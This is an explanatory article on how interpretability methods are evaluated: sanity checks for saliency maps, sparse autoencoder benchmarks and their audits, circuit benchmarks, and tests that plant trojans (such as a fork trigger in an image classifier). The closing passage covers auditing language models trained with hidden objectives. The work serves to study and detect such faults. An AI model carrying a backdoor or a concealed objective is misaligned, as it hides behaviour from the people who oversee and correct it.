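# Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods

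## Why interpretability methods are hard to compare, and what Casper asked for

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network learns from data by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes down the procedure that results. An interpretability method, or tool, takes a trained network and produces something meant to explain how it works or behaves. A database that Jacovi compiled in 2023 held 5,199 interpretability papers. In a 2023 interview for the podcast AXRP, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, said such tools appeal to safety researchers because they could help find bugs in AI systems and guide the repairs.

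Interpretability methods are hard to compare because they produce different kinds of output, with no obvious unit in common. A saliency map (also called feature attribution) is a picture marking the parts of an input to which a method attributes the model's output. Feature synthesis generates new inputs that trigger a chosen behavior, without needing a dataset that contains them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input, as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a large learned set. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular task. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations directly into likely output words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language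 about another model's activations.

Even two saliency maps of the same photograph are hard to rank, though, because there is usually no ground truth, meaning no known right answer to check an explanation against. Researchers can check an image classifier's answers against human labels, but they almost never have a correct account of its computation, since that is what they wanted the interpretability method to provide.

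So researchers use substitutes. One is a proxy metric, an easily computed score that they assume tracks the quality they care about. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled that his team spent the first half of 2024 with "some pretty mediocre metrics" for sparse autoencoders. The team could try to improve its scores, but he did not think he learned much from doing so. Another substitute is to test methods on a model where researchers have planted the answer. They may plant a trojan, a fault that makes a specific trigger in the input cause a specific wrong output, or build a model organism, a model trained to have a known unusual behavior. A third is to measure uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it, instead of scoring the explanation itself. A white-box tool, which reads or changes a model's internals,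 is naturally compared with a black-box baseline, which is what an investigator can find out from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Without such a check, researchers can't tell a correct explanation from one that is merely plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this problem can be in methods that were already widely used. The largest model they tested was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

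The simplest method they examined is the gradient. If S(x) is the score the network gives to a class for an image x, the map is ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation is almost the same but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Two more methods, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, combine gradients with the pixel values.

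In the weight test, the researchers computed a saliency map for a trained network and a photograph. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing the network had learned was left. After randomizing each layer, they recomputed the map and measured how similar it was to the original. (In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.) In a toy model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation has to change when the weights do. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are replaced cannot help anyone debug the network.

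The label test randomizes the data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The test compares this network's maps with those from a network trained on the true labels, using the same images. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example: if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

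The gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between, and are perhaps the more worrying case. Their maps still showed the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by signed importance stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the ranking by absolute importance stayed similar, and so did the picture. The bird stayed visible because an image multiplied by noise still shows through. Adebayo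 and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like Guided Backpropagation's.

Failing is therefore good reason to rule out a method for any task that depends on what the network learned, but passing proves much less. For example, a routine could feed the weights into a random-number generator and overlay the resulting speckle on the photograph. Any change to the weights would change the speckle, so the routine would pass both tests while explaining nothing. Adebayo and colleagues offered the checks as a first step toward more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tested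 that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. It also raised the possibility that randomizing the weights makes a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map might change for reasons that have little to do with what the network had learned.

People still read too much into a method passing the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the saliency maps of a new image model, finds low similarity after randomization, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The speckle routine would also pass, so passing isn't enough to support that conclusion.

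### Casper's case for useful tasks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) extended the worry beyond saliency. They argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition and that this had in some cases produced illusory progress, using saliency methods and the study of single neurons as their two examples. In 2023, Casper developed this criticism into a research program in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Since most explanations can't be checked against a ground truth, he proposed judging them as an engineer would, by whether they are useful.

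By that standard, Casper found most evaluation inadequate, and he described two problems with it. The cruder one is evaluation by intuition, in which researchers look at their results and say what they think the results mean. This treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. It also steers the field toward methods that explain simple mechanisms people can easily understand, and it rewards cherry-picking, which favors methods with the most impressive best cases. The other problem is weak, ad hoc evaluation, in which researchers report numbers that measure something of no practical interest or the very quantity the method was optimizing. Each paper also uses its own test, so researchers are free to pick one that flatters their method. Casper included some of his own earlier work in this criticism.

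To avoid choosing easy targets, Casper searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, for "interpretability" in the title and found four. Kong and Chaudhuri studied which training examples influence an image-generating model, and one of their checks was whether an example counted as influential for itself. Arenas and colleagues introduced a logical language for describing models and measured only how fast it ran on decision trees. Pan and colleagues judged that their maps could "obviously better interpret" parts of objects, but Casper did not find this obvious. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps, then scored the maps on something close to what they had trained for. Casper judged that none of the four tied its method to anything of practical value, though he acknowledged that Arenas and colleagues had set out to do theory, not to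 build a tool. Four papers judged by one person are closer to an anecdote than a survey, although Casper fixed the search rule before he knew which papers it would return.

His best illustration of the alternative is a neuron that seems to detect dogs. A researcher makes a picture of what excites the neuron, sees something doglike, and concludes by intuition that it is a dog neuron. She then runs images through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. This is better evidence but still weak, since a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Finally, she removes the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs in pictures unlike its training data, while doing as well as before on everything else. Only this last step uses the interpretation to do something to the network that she could not have done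 by guessing.

Later in the sequence Casper listed three kinds of task that could serve as benchmarks:

1. Predicting how a system will behave on interesting new inputs, for example by designing inputs that fool it or by detecting trojans.
2. Controlling the system by editing it, for example by implanting or removing a trojan without disturbing anything else.
3. Replacing the system with a simpler, reverse-engineered one, for example by recovering the function its designers used to label the training data.

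He thought these three kinds covered every case, because one can work with a system's inputs, work on the system itself, or get rid of it. His own trojan benchmark is of the first kind. Like most benchmarks at the time, it used image models, and Casper called for benchmarks on language models, which would clearly remain in use. He also wanted automated evaluation. Testing with people had taken his team time, money and effort, and when the team tried CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a substitute for people on the same multiple-choice tests, it did poorly.

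Casper's remaining request was for studies of tools in combination. He cited ImageNet, which computer vision researchers used as a shared test as well as a source of data. The rapid gains on it in the 2010s came from combining many techniques, from new training tricks to deeper networks, and no single one accounts for the improvement. Interpretability researchers mostly study one tool at a time, which Casper attributed largely to the lack of popular benchmarks. That seems at least partly right, because without a common score, nobody gets credit for showing that two old methods together beat one new one.

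### Whether interpretability can have its ImageNet

Zach Furman has doubted that the comparison holds. In an online exchange, he argued that mainstream machine learning researchers can be loose with their statistics and still converge on something that works, because a public score tied to ground truth quietly weeds out bad ideas. Interpretability has no score for whether a network's internals make sense, so he argued that the same loose habits will lead the field to fool itself. His example was *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, in which researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a 6502, a chip whose workings engineers know completely. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

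A researcher who helped create InterpBench, a collection of networks with known circuits, was more hopeful about the same example. If a chip with known workings can expose a bad method, so can a network with known workings, and the remaining problem is to build model organisms that are realistic enough. Furman agreed that this was worth doing, but he pointed out that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained network has learned the algorithm they had in mind, and that a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not be realistic. Either way, he thought, nobody could optimize for an InterpBench score with as much confidence as capabilities researchers have in their own benchmarks.

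The dilemma is most severe when a benchmark grades an explanation of the mechanism. Casper's tasks avoid part of it, because one can check whether an investigator named the right trigger, or whether an edit removed one behavior and left the others intact, without knowing the algorithm. Realism is still a concern, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose on its own.

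### From 2024 to late 2026

Casper held later work to the same standard. In early May 2024 he published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. After it appeared, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had done the first three things on his list and none of the other seven. One of those seven was finding and removing a harmful behavior *competitively*, meaning as well as other techniques could. His scoring rule gave the paper −0.74, because he had expected it to do 3.74 of the ten things and it did three. His language was strong for such a small shortfall. He complained of cherry-picked demonstrations and missing baselines, and raised the question of "safety washing".

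Some readers thought this too harsh, since it matters whether the technique works on large models at all, and independent researchers could not run that experiment. Another asked whether steering a model with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features didn't already count as a practical task. Casper replied that he would have liked to see an SAE used to make a list of edits chosen in advance, and the results compared with those of fine-tuning and other common ways of changing a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard because SAEs need so much computation up front.

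By October 2024, Casper was sorting safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers of rigor: pontification, basic science, toy or "streetlight" demonstrations, useful engineering, and net benefit to safety. He thought researchers had barely reached the fourth. His example was work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and helped skilled players learn them.

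Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls the lack of standardized evaluation a persistent challenge for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. Researchers score sparse autoencoders on how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits on how much of a behavior they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to push its outputs one way) on how far they shift the behavior. People can use all three to steer a model, but these scores do not show which steers it best. The survey also lists cherry-picked examples and missing baselines as problems, much as Casper had.

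Benchmarks such as SAEBench, for sparse autoencoders, now exist, but Barez and colleagues find that the field still lacks an accepted standard. They propose judging every method on five criteria: whether it attributes the behavior to the right components, how much of the behavior it explains, whether its findings hold when the random seed or wording changes, whether the components it identifies cause the behavior, and whether people can use the explanation. They suggest measuring the last by uplift, the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behavior with the explanation minus the probability without it. They acknowledge that computing all five takes substantial resources and that turning them into shared benchmarks remains an open problem. They also leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

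## Scores for internal features and circuits

This problem is acute for researchers who design sparse autoencoders, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. At first, they mostly compared designs on the quantities that training already optimizes.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and computes h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list h has one entry per latent, often tens of thousands in all. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_D, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. Training minimizes

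‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' activations, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Researchers call the average number of active latents L0. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k latents with the largest activations.

Researchers hope that an SAE forced to use few latents will find ones that match meaningful concepts, but the training objective doesn't measure whether they do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE, which could have a latent for every possible activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent. This SAE would get an ideal score without explaining anything.

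A common measure of reconstruction is loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the language model's usual loss (its error in predicting the next word), H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The score is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95, which looks excellent, although the loss is still 20% above normal. The score is high mainly because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much.

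### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, released in March 2025, adds seven metrics to loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues sort the eight metrics into four groups: reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and feature disentanglement (whether separate concepts have separate latents). They trained and scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

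Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect a concept. For a concept such as "this text is in French", researchers find the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts that fit the concept and texts that don't. They train a simple classifier on those k latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent tracks the concept well.

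The other concept-detection metric, feature absorption, measures a fault that sparsity encourages. An SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent needs both for a text about pigs, because every pig is a mammal. It can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", so that only one is needed. The result is sparser but harder to interpret, because what looks like a mammal latent unexpectedly fails to activate on pigs. SAEBench tests for this fault in latents for a word's first letter. A separately trained classifier supplies the direction in activation space that represents, say, "starts with S". The absorption score is the share of the SAE's representation along that direction that comes from latents other than the main "S" ones. If the main latents contribute 3 units and others contribute 1, the score for that word is 0.25.

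Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is closer to a practical task. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set to zero the few latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

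where A_base is the accuracy before the edit, A_abl the accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the concept they want. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the edit has closed 0.14 of a gap of 0.35, for a score of 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The researchers train one classifier for each of several professions, find the latents that matter most to the attorney classifier, and zero them. If the attorney classifier's accuracy falls by 12 points while the others fall by 2 on average, the contribution to the score is 0.10. A high TPP score means removing one concept has little effect on related ones.

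The remaining three metrics are simpler to state:

- **Automated interpretability:** a language model writes a description of a latent, and a language model acting as judge uses it to predict which texts activate the latent.
- **RAVEL:** an edit to the latents should change one fact the model gives about, for example, Paris (its country) without changing another (its language).
- **Unlearning:** suppressing latents linked to hazardous biology should lower the model's accuracy on that subject and no other.

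The main result was that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together in nested dictionaries, did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. These were sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. On the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, they were middling, behind TopK and several others. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs got worse at SCR, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The SCR advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia model, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its weaker representations of the concepts involved. They acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks, and they advise against combining the eight metrics into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

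### SAEs with random parts

Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency maps by randomizing the network that the maps were meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) ran a similar check on SAEs, randomizing parts of the SAE itself.

They first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which is as favorable a setup as an SAE could have. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others,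 as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

For real language models, no such correct answers are known, so Korznikov and colleagues built three SAEs with restricted training for comparison. In the *frozen decoder* version, each latent's direction is random and fixed. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder weights are random and fixed instead, so training can adjust a latent's threshold but not the pattern it responds to. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, directions start random and can move only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Everything else trains normally.

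Their headline figures put these baselines very close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. But no single baseline did this well on everything. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
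|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at causal editing. The 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which isn't fully random because its directions can turn. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given feature, and a turn of that size can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. With a much tighter limit of 0.95, however, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, so this freedom to turn can't be the whole explanation.

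Across three layers in two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore helps, but often by less than one would expect if these scores measured the discovery of real features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the result as a criticism of the metrics rather than a rejection of SAEs.

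### Chanin's audit

Three months later David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He first measured noise by scoring one SAE five times, changing only the random seed. Most metrics varied by around 1% or less, but TPP was far noisier. With the 50 most relevant latents removed, its mean was 0.094 and its standard deviation 0.021.

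Noise between runs matters because researchers often compare two SAEs on one run each. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is then 2.78 × √2, or about 3.93, times the standard deviation. For TPP, which has a standard deviation of 0.021, that is about 0.083. A rival SAE would have to score about 0.18, almost double the current score, for one run of each to show that it was better. For the newer *sae-probes* version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, the threshold is 0.004 on a score of 0.763.

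A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. These are more realistic than independent random directions, because some features can occur only when a broader parent feature does, and some are far more common than others. He trained 35 SAEs on this data and checked whether the metrics ranked them by how closely their latents matched the true features. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting, with 10 latents removed. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so at that setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked an SAE that Chanin had constructed to be perfect below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

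Chanin also tracked the scores through training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that the SAEs got worse. SCR also fell at its standard setting for two of the four SAEs. In a harder test, Chanin trained four slight variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Of 34 metrics, counting each setting separately, only seven reliably distinguished the variants. Four were plain reconstruction measures, and the other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two settings of sae-probes. On several metrics, including standard SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

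Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and calls sae-probes the most reliable metric he tested. But sae-probes can't detect a faulty decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent fired when it normally would but contributed some other latent's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because these metrics never use the decoder, while RAVEL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. This probably explains part of why Korznikov and colleagues found that a frozen random decoder did little harm on sparse probing but a lot on causal editing, which depends on the decoder.

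The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they led. Their lead on SCR was too large to be just noise, but SCR can rank a perfect SAE below ordinary ones, so a high score is poor evidence of quality. Their low absorption is separate evidence in their favor, on a metric Chanin did not audit.

SAEBench remained the standard benchmark in October 2026, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that reconstruction and sparse probing scores came close to their full-data levels with very little data, but the features kept changing as training continued. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million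 tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Two SAEs can thus have similar scores but largely different features, which makes it harder to claim that a particular latent is a feature of the model.

### Circuits with and without a known answer

Circuit research has the advantage that researchers can build a network around a circuit they have chosen. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models). The program is written in a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The mechanism is known exactly, but the weights are not trained and look unlike those of ordinary networks. InterpBench, released in 2024, trains its networks instead. During training, it swaps activations between pairs of inputs and penalizes the network whenever its output differs from what the intended algorithm would give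 after the same swap. It also penalizes any influence from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting networks are closer to ordinary trained ones, and their circuits are still known.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one such network and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its four tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

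In the circuit track, a method picks out the connections it rates as important. The evaluators keep those and replace everything else with activations from a counterfactual input, here the same sentence with the names exchanged. They then compute faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the counterfactual one, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the fully replaced model scores "Mary" 4 points below "John", and the circuit scores "Mary" 2 points above "John". Then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

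One circuit can score higher than another just by being bigger, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, and lower is better. A circuit can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because leaving out components that hurt performance may make it outperform the full model.

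EAP-IG-inputs, the method that did best on average, estimates the effects of all connections together from gradients, averaged over several steps between the original input and the counterfactual. Measuring the effects directly, by replacing one connection's activation at a time and seeing how much the answer changes, is very slow in a large model. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, its circuits' distance from the full model was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits.

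The methods ranked differently on the network with a known circuit, where the evaluators could check how often a method rated a true connection above a false one. The closely related EAP-IG-activations led with 0.81, and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71. The slow direct method scored 0.28, worse than random guessing, although it had the best faithfulness on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suspect that its slowness, which forced them to use fewer examples, explains its uneven results. This test covers only one circuit for one task, but it shows that a method can find a circuit that reproduces one model's behavior well and still be poor at finding the true connections in another.

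The other track starts from a hypothesis about how the model works. For addition, the hypothesis might be that the model stores whether to carry a one. A method proposes where in the activations that variable is stored. The evaluators run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace the proposed part of the activations with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the method has found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer.

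Distributed alignment search generally led this track. It learns directions in activation space by training on the hypothesis itself, which gives it an advantage over methods that find features without supervision. A more informative comparison is between SAE features and neurons, the individual numbers in the activation. Researchers developed SAEs largely because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but in MIB, SAE features did no better than neurons selected by the same procedure. On easy science questions with Gemma-2-2B, neurons averaged 82% at locating the answer and SAE features averaged 70%. On addition, the scores were 33% and 32%.

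A shared task later in 2025 invited other researchers to beat these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams. Averaging several existing methods produced the best-performing circuits, while discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples produced the circuits closest to the full model. One team entered the variable track and beat distributed alignment search, partly with nonlinear methods. Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible may be able to "find" a variable that the model doesn't contain.

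In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (July 2026) questioned how much one can conclude from a circuit even when it preserves the model's behavior. They trained ordinary transformers, and others with most of their weights forced to zero, to predict the next step of simple logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared the circuits in the two kinds of model. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but high when they compared the ten most important attention heads (the components that move information between words). However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

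MIB avoids some of this trouble by fixing the counterfactual inputs and averaging over circuit sizes, but its scores still depend on those choices. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. They supported some of their own findings with evidence beyond circuit overlap. When they removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for proofs combining several rules, a sparse model got worse at those proofs but mostly kept its performance on proofs that needed one rule.

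## Tests that ask a tool to find a planted fault

Finding faults in a network is one of the useful tasks that Casper wanted benchmarks to cover, and an investigator may be able to do it without working out the network's circuits. Researchers seldom know what faults a trained network has, so they plant some. For example, they might train an image classifier to label any photograph that contains a fork as a cicada. Because they know about this fault, they can check whether a tool leads people to it.

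A test set without the trigger can't reveal a trojan, because the trojan has no effect on any image in it. When Casper, Li and colleagues planted trojans in a classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. That score alone would have given no reason to suspect that forks triggered one of the trojans.

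### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The benchmark has 12 trojans, four of each of three types. A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image. For example, a smiley face makes the network label the image "bullfrog". A style trojan responds to the texture of the whole image, so the network labels a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans as a ruler. A natural-feature trojan responds to an object already in the photograph, such as the fork. The patch and style trojans worked on 82–100% of new images with the trigger, but the natural-feature ones worked on only 31–43%. The natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic, since ordinary classifiers learn similar associations, for example between tennis balls and dogs.

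Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods under favorable conditions, giving each one images that already contained a patch. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and the patch's true position. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues had used. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Even a perfect score would have had limited practical value because, as Casper told Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, an engineer who already has images with such glaring triggers would probably do better just to study them.

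Feature synthesis doesn't need such images. It adjusts an image step by step to raise the network's score for the target class, such as cicada, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own, which differ mainly in the kinds of image they can produce. Some adjust pixels fairly directly. Two others, RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen, work through an image generator, so their results look more like real objects. RFLA-Perturb changes the generator's internal activations to make one patch at a time, while RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to make many. Another method, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of ordinary image patches for those the network represents most like the synthetic patches.

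For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, which made 1,000 people in all. These are the percentages who chose correctly, averaged over the trojans of each type, for five of the methods and for all nine together:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
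|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualization of the target class (better version) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR, an older trojan-recovery method | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method averaged 47% and all nine together 49%. Casper cites this as a reason to combine tools, although the gap is not statistically significant. A better reason is that the best method varies by trojan. Picking the best one for each trojan after seeing the results would give an average of about 72%. A real investigator can't do that, and people shown the results of all nine methods at once apparently had trouble telling which images to trust. They did worse than guessing on style trojans, where every method failed.

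The fork trojan shows how erratic the results were. Using RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people identified it correctly, but only 1% did using the close variant RFLA-Gen. RFLA-Gen's images had what looked like a pile of spaghetti in the middle, with gray stripes behind it that resembled the tines of a fork, and people answered "bowl". Casper told Filan that he would probably have said "fork", because he knows that feature detectors respond strongly to stripes. The survey takers were online workers who had been given no explanation of the methods, so he thinks the scores are probably a lower bound on what the tools can do.

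Replacing people with CLIP, which matches images with text, would have produced a very different ranking. Across the nine methods, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was lowest for RFLA-Perturb, at 6%, and highest, at 21%, for a method with which people did no better than chance.

Casper and colleagues warn that the results may depend on details of the survey, which had only 12 trojans and used only multiple-choice questions. They also note that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. For these reasons, they are unsure how much failure on the benchmark counts against a tool. But if trojans are easier to find than real bugs, failure seems to count more against a tool, because a tool that misses an easy fault is unlikely to find a hard one.

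### The 2024 competition

A 2024 competition invited other researchers to beat the 49% record. A second challenge was to identify four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network by any means. This tested tools when used by the people who knew them best. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modified version of RFLA-Gen set a new record on the original 12 trojans.

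The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries found the spoon, but only the modified RFLA-Gen and TextCAVs found all four. TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures, estimates how sensitive the network's score for a class is to a concept such as "carrot", using only the concept's name. To automate the search, its developer ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet classifier was. The modified RFLA-Gen also used differences between trojaned and clean networks. Such comparisons are a large advantage, but an investigator of a real system may not have a clean version to compare it with.

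Across the original study and the competition, at least one method helped people find each patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the tools were inadequate or whether textures are too hard for survey takers to recognize.

### AuditBench

Language models needed a different kind of test because their worrying faults are often tendencies in their output that no single object triggers. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what hidden objective their colleagues had trained into it, and three teams found it. But a team can take such a test only once per model, since afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models instead of one, and replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation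 without knowing the answer.

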